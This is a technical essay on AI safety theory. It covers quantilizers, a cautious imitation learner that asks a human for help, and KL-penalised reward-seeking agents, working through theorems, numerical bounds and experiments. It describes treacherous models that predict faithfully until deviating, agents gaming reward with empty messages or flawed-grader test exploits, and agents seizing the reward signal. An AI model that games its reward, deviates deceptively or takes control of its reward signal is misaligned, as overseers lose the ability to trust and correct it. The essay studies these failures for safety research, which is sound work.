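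### Is the factor large enough to be useful?

The bound limits good events as strictly as bad ones. If the human would think of a brilliant sales plan once in a billion conversations, the 1% quantilizer uses it at most once in ten million. To always choose a plan that the human chooses with probability r, a quantilizer needs a factor of 1/r, and the limit on the leak probability becomes p/r. This limit is 10⁻⁵ for a plan that the human finds once in ten thousand tries, or at most ten expected leaks in a million conversations, and it is 1 for a plan as rare as the leak.

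Quantilizers therefore suit tasks in which humans produce useful plans much more often than they cause disasters. One condition Carey lists in his post is that outperforming the demonstrator by a small factor of 1/f must be enough. In 2019 he considered it an open question whether any important task meets this condition. A designer can improve the ratio of useful plans to disasters by changing the base distribution. Experts with plenty of time find good plans more often than hurried novices do, and they need not cause more disasters.

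Another objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimiser with a narrow output channel. An optimiser that can only name an entry in a fixed list of random human plans, using n bits, can pick the best of 2ⁿ plans. A quantilizer with f = 2⁻ⁿ does roughly the same, and at f = 1%, n is about 6.6 bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and found it unsatisfactory, so the comparison suggests that quantilizing adds little.

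The comparison is sound, but how much it matters depends on the list. Choosing one of 100 human plans takes 6.6 bits. The list contains a leak with probability at most 100p, and the worst the optimiser can do is choose it. The objection is much stronger when f is very small. For example, almost no random computer programs are useful, so f would have to be tiny if they were the base distribution, and a hundred bits may be enough to specify a short and dangerous program. Neither argument covers a system that can affect the world other than through its choice from the list.

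An older worry is that an agent that accepts any plan with good enough expected utility might build a powerful maximiser and hand it the task, since that plan qualifies. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximiser isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. The bound implies that a 1% quantilizer builds one at most 100 times as often as the human would. That is reassuring if the base distribution comes from people who almost never build maximisers, but much less so if it comes from a company whose engineers build them every day.

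## An imitator that asks for help when it is unsure

A quantilizer needs a base distribution in which leaks are already rare, and training on the sales representative's recordings cannot guarantee one. In their work on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues let the learner hand the decision back to the human at any step and learn from what the human does. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Their imitator learns in one continuous run, without restarts or a separate training phase. Their later work on reward-seeking agents uses a cautious imitator of this kind as a base policy.

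As long as the true model of the human is among those the imitator still has under consideration, the imitator is never more than twice as likely as the human to take any given action in any given situation. This is a strong guarantee when a single action causes the harm. The published theorem covers every event, including those that build up over many actions, but its guarantee is far weaker. Its upper bound on q falls only as 1/ln(1/p)³ and exceeds 1 for any realistic p. The chance that the true model drops out of consideration adds a constant that remains however small p is.

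### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a finite or countable set of models of the human. Each model gives a probability for every action after any history and has a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. Whenever the human acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights, because they carry no information about the human.

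The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and puts a model in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a parameter between 0 and 1. A smaller α gives a larger set, but the set never holds more than 1/α models.

For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with exactly that probability. When the models disagree, these minima add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability,

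θ = 1 − Σ_a min_π π(a | h),

it asks the human to act instead. Here h is the history so far and π runs over the top set.

Suppose the top set holds two equally weighted models of the sales representative. The true model leaks with probability 10⁻⁹, and a rival leaks half the time. An imitator that averaged them would leak 25% of the time. The conservative imitator instead uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each action, so it leaks with probability 10⁻⁹ and gives the ordinary reply with probability one half. The other half of the time it asks the human, who leaks with probability 10⁻⁹, so the total chance of a leak is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Each ordinary reply by the human halves the rival's weight relative to the true model's. With α = 10⁻⁵, the rival leaves the top set after 17 such replies, and from then on the imitator acts alone.

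### A travel agent with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent decides which of four features the restaurant should have: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an interior worth photographing. The probability that the agent chooses a given feature for a given client is fixed at 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve probabilities describe the agent completely, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a restaurant lacks one.

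The simulation ran for 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, and about 12,300 of those steps contained a request. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the human an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of requests, and no client quit.

Cohen and colleagues also show the state of one run at step 1,000, when the imitator was still very cautious. For one combination of features for the second client, the leading model gave a probability of 22% and another model gave 11%. The data made the second model about four million times less likely than the leader, but it was still in the top set, so the imitator used 11%, the lowest probability in that set. Repeating the calculation from the posterior weights for all 16 combinations gives minima that add up to 37%. The imitator would therefore have asked for help with this client's next request 63% of the time, although the weights imply that the human had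 already answered 44 of the client's requests.

### What Cohen and colleagues prove

Let w be the prior weight on the true model and |A| the number of available actions. The theorems use the constant

s = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

By Theorem 2, the true model stays in the top set, however long the imitator runs, with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof uses the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w and changes only when the human acts. When the human takes action a, the inverse weight is multiplied by m(a)/d(a), where d(a) is the human's probability of choosing a and m(a) is the probability that the weighted average of all the models gives it. The average of this factor over the human's choices is the sum of m(a), which is at most 1, so the inverse weight never rises on average. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1/w and never rises on average has at most an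 α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α. As long as the inverse weight stays below 1/α, the true model's weight exceeds α, which is enough to keep it in the top set.

Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks for help. The expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life satisfies

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ s.

The derivation of s starts with a learner that observes every action. For this learner, a weighted mixture of the best n models has a total expected squared error of at most 6/w + 3. Recovering one model's prediction from two such mixtures, one with it and one without, requires dividing by its share of the mixture, which is at least α, so squared errors grow by a factor of up to 1/α². Adding up the errors of as many as 1/α models contributes a third factor of 1/α. This limits the sum of θ² for a learner that observes every action. The imitator sees the human act only with probability θ at each step,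 so for it only the sum of θ³ is limited.

The expected number of queries can grow without limit even though the sum of cubes is finite, as it would if θ fell as 1/√t. But the theorem limits the expected number of queries over t steps to (t²s)^(1/3), so the share of steps on which the imitator asks for help shrinks towards zero.

Theorem 4 bounds the reverse KL over t steps, on the condition that the true model never leaves the top set. Up to correction factors that are close to 1 when α is much smaller than w, the bound is again (t²s)^(1/3) nats. The divergence per step therefore goes to zero as t grows, but the bound on the total keeps growing. Cohen presented the results on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). When Paul Christiano asked how much data would bring the KL divergence over trajectories down to a chosen small value,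 Cohen replied that his bound does not approach zero with any amount of data.

Theorem 5 concerns events. Let A be any event within the first t steps that has probability p under the human, and let q′ be the imitator's probability that A happens and the true model never leaves the top set. Then

q′ ≤ t²s / (ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + z))³, with z = (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3.

When p is extremely small, the terms other than ln(1/p) hardly matter, and the bound is roughly t²s/ln(1/p)³.

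Theorems 4 and 5 assume fairness, and they require it of the human as well as the environment.

### Where the cube of the logarithm comes from

To derive the event bound, consider first a single step in which the human takes action a with probability d(a), and suppose the true model is in the top set. The imitator takes a on its own with the minimum probability that any model in the set assigns to a, which is at most d(a). Asking the human adds another θ × d(a). The imitator's total probability of taking a is therefore at most (1 + θ) d(a), so L, the log-likelihood ratio of the whole run, is at most the sum of ln(1 + θ) over the steps, which is at most the sum of θ.

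The truncation inequality turns this into a bound by a shorter route than the one Cohen and colleagues take. If the sum of θ over t steps exceeds λ, the sum of θ³ must exceed λ³/t², because the cubes are smallest when all the θ are equal. By Theorem 1, the average sum of cubes is at most s, so the chance that it exceeds λ³/t² is at most t²s/λ³ (Markov's inequality). The truncation inequality then gives

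q′ ≤ e^λ p + t²s/λ³.

The first term stays small until λ gets close to ln(1/p), so the best λ is a little below that value. The second term then becomes roughly t²s/ln(1/p)³. The derivation has a technical gap, because θ depends on who acted at earlier steps and the human's own conversations contain no such record. To fill it, we can attach a random record to each human conversation, drawn with the probabilities that the imitator had asked for help, given the actions taken. This leaves the human's probability of A unchanged.

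In the published proof, Cohen and colleagues look only at the runs in which A happens and the true model stays in the top set. These have total probability q′, so the average sum of cubes among them can be at most s/q′. The average sum of θ is then at most (t²s/q′)^(1/3), and the step-by-step inequality leads to

q′ ≤ p × exp((t²s/q′)^(1/3)).

Solving this for q′ requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of x e^x, and replacing it with logarithms produces the formula in Theorem 5. The truncation argument loses little by comparison. Choosing λ to make its two terms equal gives a sum exactly twice the published bound in its Lambert W form, and no λ gives a sum below that bound.

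Both proofs end in a logarithm because Theorem 1 limits θ only on average over the imitator's runs. A very unlikely event may consist of just those runs in which the models disagree for much longer than usual, and the rarer the event, the more extreme those runs can be. Theorem 5 still improves on Theorem 4. Let x = (t²s)^(1/3)/ln(1/p). Combined with the logarithmic bound for reverse KL, Theorem 4 limits q′ to about x, while Theorem 5 limits it to about x³, which is smaller whenever x is below 1.

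### The bound in numbers

With two actions, a prior weight of one in a thousand on the true model, and α = 10⁻⁵, s is 2 × 24,012 × 10¹⁵, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. Its cube root is about 3.6 million.

The bound on q′ is below 1 only if ln(1/p) exceeds (t²s)^(1/3). For a single step, this requires p to be below e^(−3.6 million), a decimal point followed by about 1.6 million zeros. Limiting q′ to one in a million requires p to be below e^(−364 million). The sales representative's p is e^(−20.7), or about one in a billion, which is far too large for the bound to limit q′.

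A much simpler argument gives a better bound. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double a probability, so q′ ≤ 2^t p.

| Steps t | Theorem 5 limits q′ to less than 1 if p is below | 2^t p is less than 1 if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^(−3.6 million) | 0.5 |
| 30 | e^(−35 million) | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | e^(−364 million) | e^(−693) |
| 1,000,000 | e^(−36 billion) | e^(−693,000) |

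For up to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ steps, or more than four trillion years at one step per second, the doubling argument gives a tighter limit than Theorem 5 in every case where Theorem 5 gives one. But at p = 10⁻⁹, the doubling argument gives a limit below 1 for only 29 steps, while a conversation in the running example takes 1,000.

The limit on queries is equally weak with these numbers. The bound on the expected number, (t²s)^(1/3), is smaller than t only after 4.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, so until then Theorem 1 does not rule out an imitator that asks at every step. The travel agent's typical behaviour is far below the theoretical limit. If its models start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum of θ³ in a run cannot exceed the number of steps and was probably below 500.

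Theorem 5 remains too weak for rare events under other settings. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the human always acts, then treating the posterior as the new prior, which could raise w a great deal. At the extreme, w is 1 and the imitator already knows the human. Even then, if α is 0.01, s is 7.2 × 10⁷, and p must be below e^(−416), or about 10⁻¹⁸¹, for the theorem to give a limit below 1 on a single step. For a one-in-a-billion event, the limit is below 1 only if α is above 0.2, and then the guarantee that the true model stays in the top set has a failure probability of 20% or more.

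These figures reflect the proof more than the imitator's behavior. The paper leaves open whether the dependence on α can be improved. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen asks for help tightening the bounds and expects that they could be made much tighter. The current bounds show that the probability goes to zero as p does, but they give little information about its value for any particular p.

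### The additive term

Theorem 5 covers only the runs in which the true model stays in the top set. To bound the probability of A itself, we have to add the chance that it leaves:

q ≤ q′ + α/w.

With w = 10⁻³ and α = 10⁻⁵, the extra term is 1%. Like the floor δ in the relaxed multiplicative bound, it does not shrink with p, and even a perfect bound on q′ would not remove it.

However, the 1% covers the imitator's whole lifetime, while the earlier additive bounds applied to each conversation separately. Over a million conversations, the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is still at most 1%. If nothing else could go wrong, the company would face at most a 1% chance of any leak, compared with 0.1% for the human. The expected number of leaks could be as high as 10,000, because the imitator might leak in every conversation of a bad run.

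Lowering α reduces this term but makes s much larger. To bring α/w down to one in a million, α must be 10⁻⁹, and Theorem 5 then requires p to be below e^(−36 billion) for a single step.

The 1% is also a worst case, because the imitator may not leak even if the true model drops out of the top set. A leak is likely only if every model remaining in the set gives it a substantial probability, since a single low probability keeps the minimum low. The theorem doesn't rely on this protection because it has to hold for any set of rival models.

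### Harm that takes a single action

The step-by-step inequality gives a much better guarantee than Theorem 5 if the human is careful in every situation and not only on average. Suppose the human's chance of leaking the list at any step is at most p₀, whatever has happened before. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's chance of leaking is at most 2p₀ at each step and 2tp₀ over t steps. Cohen and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from their inequality. With p₀ = 10⁻¹² and 1,000 steps, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per conversation, twice the human's limit.

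The usefulness of this bound depends on what counts as an action. The assumption is plausible if an action is a whole email, but it fails if an action is a single word, because a person who has somehow typed half of the customer list will probably type the rest. The danger then comes from the imitator's earlier steps, each of which can make the path to such a situation up to twice as likely. This is why the general bound contains a factor of 2^t.

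An imitator of this kind could also limit that factor directly. It can calculate θ before it acts, so it can keep a running total over each conversation and let the human finish the conversation if the next step would push the total above some level λ. The likelihood ratio of each step is exactly 1 while the human acts, so the ratio for the whole conversation is at most e^λ. This restores the multiplicative bound q′ ≤ e^λ p, provided the human's leak rate is p in each conversation whatever happened in earlier ones. At λ = 5, the limit for the sales representative is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The additive term remains, and the human has to do much of the work early on, when a single step can use up 0.63 of the total, as it did for the travel agent.

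### When none of the models is the human

All the theorems assume that the true policy is one of the imitator's models. The set of models can be very large. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program that computes a policy in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. The set then includes the policy of any person whom such a program could describe exactly, but a 1,000-bit program has a weight of only about 10⁻³⁰¹. If α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming the true policy is in the set is unrealistic in many contexts, since a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They conjecture that if the best available approximation rarely causes a disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either.

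The minimum rule gives some support to this conjecture. While a model m is in the top set, the imitator's chance of taking an action on its own is at most m's probability of taking it. So an approximate model that gives leaks a tiny probability protects against them as well as the true model does, as long as it stays in the top set. But the proof of Theorem 2 works only for the true model, so an approximate one may drop out. Suppose a careless model predicts the human's ordinary emails better than this careful one, by an average of 0.001 nats per action. After about 4,600 queries, the careful model's weight relative to the careless one's has fallen by a factor of 100, which is the whole margin between w and α in the example. The models' different predictions about leaks hardly slow this, because the human almost never leaks and almost never faces a situation that would show which model is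 right about leaks.

Most of the discussion under michaelcohen's post concerned models that deliberately make false predictions. The inner alignment problem is that a learning algorithm may select a model with its own goals. Such a model, which participants called treacherous, could predict the human accurately until a false prediction would serve those goals. Cohen proposes asking the human whenever plausible models disagree, so that a treacherous model's false prediction triggers a query instead of an action.

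Christiano gave an example in which the imitator has to ask for help many times. There are N equally weighted models, one of them true, and N decisions that could end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. Every decision therefore splits the models N − 1 to one, and the imitator has to ask every time because it cannot tell which side is right. The number of queries is 1/w, where w is the true model's starting weight, and Christiano thinks that w for a realistic model of a person may be below 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this example and added that his own bound is worse. He considers the example far-fetched, though, because at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one would probably fail to predict the first paragraph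 a person wrote. Early observations would therefore raise the true model's weight exponentially.

Once only good predictors remain, the number of queries depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' total weight to the true model's weight. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a scheme for humans who always act the same way in the same situation. The imitator asks for help whenever the two possible actions have nearly equal support. If treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ, it needs on the order of ln(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, that is about 15 queries, while the theorems' limits are far larger. Christiano accepted the result for such humans but gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since a treacherous model might take 100 fewer bits to describe than an honest one. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter,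 because a treacherous model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be longer than another program that generates it.

Neither of them has a way to measure the ratio, which matters for α as well as for the number of queries. Koen Holtman's example shows what happens when α is too large. Ten billion models start with equal weight and make identical predictions until a certain day, when all the wrong ones predict the same harmful action. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds 10,000 models and almost certainly excludes the true one, so the imitator takes the harmful action. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set holds all ten billion and the imitator asks for help. Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for α = 10⁻⁴, because α/w is then a million.

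Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, explain why they reject several published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten human survival, including one by Christiano and the deceptive alignment argument of Evan Hubinger and colleagues. If they are right, treacherous models are less of a concern, but an imitator can still make ordinary mistakes about rare actions.

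A practical version would need an approximate posterior, such as a group of separately trained neural networks. Vlad Mikulik pointed out in the same discussion that the networks could all make the same mistake, and Hubinger cited evidence that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike. Cohen agreed about correlated errors and said he claims a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. In the sales representative example, ten networks trained on the same million recordings, none of which contains a leak, might all give leaking a probability of one in a million. Their minimum would then also be one in a million, a thousand times the human's rate, and because the networks agree, the imitator would not ask for help.

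## A reward-seeking agent kept close to a learned imitator

An imitator is at best as good as the person it copies. To get better results, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that get a high reward. The reward never captures exactly what the developers want, so they limit how far the trained agent may move from the imitator. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is trained to get high predicted ratings, with a penalty for its reverse KL from its starting point.

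The agent adds a third distribution over trajectories, G, to the human's P and the imitator's Q. Let g = G(A) be the probability that the agent leaks the customer list. Training on recordings keeps KL(P‖Q) small, and the penalty keeps KL(G‖Q) small. Q is the second argument of both divergences, so each is large when Q gives too little probability to something the other policy does, and neither grows much when Q gives too much probability to something the human avoids.

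### Two small divergences that do not add up

Cohen and colleagues prove that the two limits together do not bound KL(G‖P), the agent's divergence from the human. Suppose the only decision is whether to leak. The human never leaks, and the imitator leaks with probability ε/2, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. The imitator's forward KL from the human is then ln(1/(1 − ε/2)), which is below ε. Let the agent be identical to the imitator, so that its reverse KL from the imitator is zero, which satisfies any limit on it. Because the agent sometimes leaks and the human never does, KL(G‖P) is infinite.

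At ε = 0.01 the agent in this proof leaks in only 0.5% of conversations, so an infinite divergence does not imply that leaks are common. Leaks become common when the agent uses its allowed divergence from the imitator to make them more likely. Suppose the imitator is within 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ nats of a human who never leaks. It may then leak with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about once in 22,000 conversations. Making an event of probability p certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, which is 10 here, so an agent allowed 10 nats may leak every time.

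Few imitators would come that close to a human. By Foster and colleagues' formula, training one that does takes about 4.4 million recorded conversations, with the same modest policy class as before. Each additional nat in the agent's budget multiplies that number by 2.7, so a 20-nat budget would require 97 billion. An imitator at the running example's ε = 0.01 may leak in 0.995% of conversations, and an agent kept close to it could then leak in every conversation with a budget of 4.6 nats.

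Using a stricter measure to keep the agent close to the imitator does not bring the imitator any closer to the human. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1% of the human's own plans leaks at most once in ten million conversations. If it samples from the best 1% of this imitator's plans, the limit is 100 × 0.995%, or 99.5%.

### What happens in an unprecedented situation

These numbers are worst cases, and an imitator's errors need not involve leaks. But Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that even when an imitator reasons as carefully as possible from its data, an agent kept close to it can still do nearly anything in a new situation.

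Their imitator is Bayesian, like the one that asks for help, but it acts on the weighted average of its models' probabilities instead of the minimum. Its models are all the computer programs that give probabilities for what comes next, and a program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ. This scheme, Solomonoff induction, idealises learning with a preference for simple explanations, and no computer can run it exactly.

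Let U be the agent's utility function, which lies between 0 and 1, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. One of their examples is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below the best expected utility still achievable, some policy has expected utility above v and a reverse KL from the imitator of at most Δ bits, where

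Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × the imitator's probability of the history so far) + d,

and d is a constant. In nats this is 0.69Δ. The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 where its proof multiplies, which gives a looser limit.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's set with a modified copy. The copy behaves exactly like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. This change adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the copy's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. The originals' weights add up to 1, so the copies hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it.

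This limits every likelihood ratio, so the proof also covers an agent with a max-divergence limit of at least 0.69Δ nats.

Δ does not depend on how careful the human is, on how long the agent runs after the switch or directly on how many recordings the imitator has seen. More recordings help only by using up the simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In their proof, the event is the clock reaching a time step with a short description, and the result does not limit how far off that step is. The number 10¹² is simple to describe, but at one step per second it is about 32,000 years away. An agent with a limited lifetime can use only the new situations that occur within it. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions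 after enormous amounts of training data.

Whether the theorem matters for a given budget depends on the size of Δ. The third term can be kept small, even though the probability of a long history is a tiny number with many digits, because v is free. We can choose v to make the product a power of two, which gives up at most half the achievable utility, and naming an exponent of around a billion takes a few dozen bits. Cohen and colleagues describe d as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements, which could easily be several hundred bits. If Δ is 500, the switch takes up to 347 nats, and the theorem gives no reason to worry about an agent with 20 nats for its whole life.

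A lifetime budget is rarely that small. Over a million conversations, the running example's 0.01 nats per conversation add up to enough for a Δ of 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes of program. Imitating uses none of this budget, so by the chain rule, an agent that copies the imitator until E happens still has all of it when it switches. Separate limits on each conversation prevent the agent from saving its budget from one conversation to the next. It could still switch with a small probability. At 347 nats per switch, a limit of 0.01 nats allows a probability of about one in 35,000.

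The existence of a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward does not alone show that the agent is dangerous. We also have to assume that such reward is available only through unsafe means, such as taking control of the reward signal, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. Cohen and colleagues think both assumptions are fairly plausible for very capable agents. They concede that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm, but they support its relevance by citing Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

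### The silent teacher

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The imitator was Mixtral's base version, trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

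The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, did not work for them. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, a small network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence equaled that amount.

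They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Leaving it out is reasonable for a study of what a good optimiser does, but it makes the 10-nat result look more consistent than it was.

The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty messages take up few tokens. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, because base models continue the patterns in their context, so the agents could go on while using almost no more of the budget. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript. The 10-nat budget was too small for that switch, and the agents with that budget did not always keep the student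 silent.

Cohen and colleagues retrained agents on 512-token conversations with the same total divergence budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, yet empty messages were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. They advise developers to think about total divergence, since the average per token can be low even when an agent diverges sharply to change course and then behaves badly for a long stretch with little further divergence.

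Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it picked the policy with the smaller budget. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Pair | Smaller budget judged better | Smaller budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
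| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The experiment includes no human whose behaviour anyone could measure, so Cohen and colleagues guess that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. That may well be right. They conclude that the agent must be more than 10 nats from the process that produced Mixtral's training data, although it is at most 10 from Mixtral. This follows only if the agent falls silent in every conversation. If it does so in half of them, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion for silence alone to show a divergence of more than 10 nats.

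The experiment also does not test the most distinctive part of the theory. According to the theorem, policies that earn nearly the most reward have a small KL divergence from the imitator because they have short descriptions in terms of the reward. Silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing unprecedented happened in these conversations, and the only harm was that the teacher was rude. The experiment does show that an optimiser can steer a predictive model into a simple pattern that the model would seldom start by itself, with only a small KL divergence.

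In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. In both cases an optimiser exploits a faulty target while staying within a small allowed distance. The reader wondered whether it would help to apply the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, which nobody in the discussion had tried. A transcript of mutual silence might look much stranger in summary than token by token.

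### Later tests of the penalty

Experiments since then have mostly tested whether a KL penalty stops reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They measure hacks that appear in ordinary test runs, so they give little information about one-in-a-billion events.

The penalty clearly worked in one study. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader gave full marks whenever the model's own test function ran without an error, even if the test was empty. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 42% to 55% of the model's answers, depending on the system prompt, combined a wrong solution with a test that exploited this flaw. None did when training included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

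The penalised model's accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the untrained model's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. The evidence that it prevented useful change is thin, because ordinary training raised accuracy by only 0 to 7 points and its results varied by up to 6 points between runs. They got better results by training the model under a different prompt and penalising only its behaviour under the default one. Cheating then stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy was about as high as after ordinary training. They suggest that their penalty makes cheating rarer during training, so the learning algorithm has fewer chances to find and reinforce it. That mechanism would not restrain an agent that could work out the exploit by planning.

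Other results are less favourable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge model that did not reason before scoring. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was about the same with no penalty as with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) covers penalties that keep an agent close to a known safe policy. When the best policy was far from the safe one, often no penalty strength both stopped the hacking and allowed the improvement.

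*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where the penalty did harm. Its grader accepts some hacks along with correct answers, and a KL penalty holds the model to the starting model's mix of the two. In a setting where training without a penalty made hacks rarer, a strong penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

It is no longer accurate to describe all cutting-edge language models as agents with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2024. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes omits the penalty, and gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. A better reward is one reason to omit it. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, which may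 overrate unfamiliar responses, but the agent did better without the penalty when the reward model had been further trained to be pessimistic.

### Rewards with extreme errors

The size of the reward's errors matters as well as their direction. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward is the true utility plus an error, what a reverse KL limit achieves depends on how often the error is extreme.

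A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k. Suppose that, under the imitator, the chance that the reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. If an agent raises the chance of a reward above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, its average reward goes up by at least about 10, and its reverse KL is only 0.02 nats. A rarer and more extreme outcome can give the same gain with a smaller KL. For example, raising the chance of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ gives a reverse KL of 0.0003 nats.

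If the imitator's reward has a heavy tail, the agent can reach any average reward with a KL as close to zero as desired, by giving probability c/t to outcomes with reward above t and making t large enough. The KL is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over those outcomes' original probability, and with a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than t. With an exponential tail it grows as fast as t, so the KL does not shrink to zero. If the imitator's chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), raising the average reward by 10 requires a KL of at least 7.6 nats by any method.

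Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true utility has a light tail, its average must approach the imitator's average as the KL goes to zero, so these gains in reward bring no matching gain in true utility. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the agent's true utility is no better than the imitator's, however high its reward, and under their assumptions nothing worse happens. The same small probabilities matter more if rare outcomes can also be extremely harmful. If a leak does a billion units of harm, a 10⁻⁵ chance of a leak in each conversation means an expected harm of 10,000 units per conversation.

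Developers who penalise divergence instead of capping it choose a coefficient β, and the agent maximises expected reward minus β times its reverse KL from the imitator, in nats. If the agent alone determines the trajectory, as a language model does when it writes one response, the best policy multiplies the imitator's probability of each trajectory by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. When rewards span a range of at most R, no trajectory becomes more than e^(R/β) times as likely as under the imitator, which is a multiplicative bound. With a heavy-tailed reward, the factors e^(reward/β) have an infinite average under the imitator, and there is no best policy because a more extreme one always scores higher.

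Bounding the reward therefore prevents this failure, but it does not help with unprecedented situations, because the utility in Cohen and colleagues' theorem already lies between 0 and 1.

If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, then the true utility grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Independence is a strong assumption, but a natural weaker one, that the error averages zero for responses of every quality, is not enough. If the error varies widely for middling responses and not at all for very good or very bad ones, selecting ever higher rewards picks middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, and the average quality returns to where it started.

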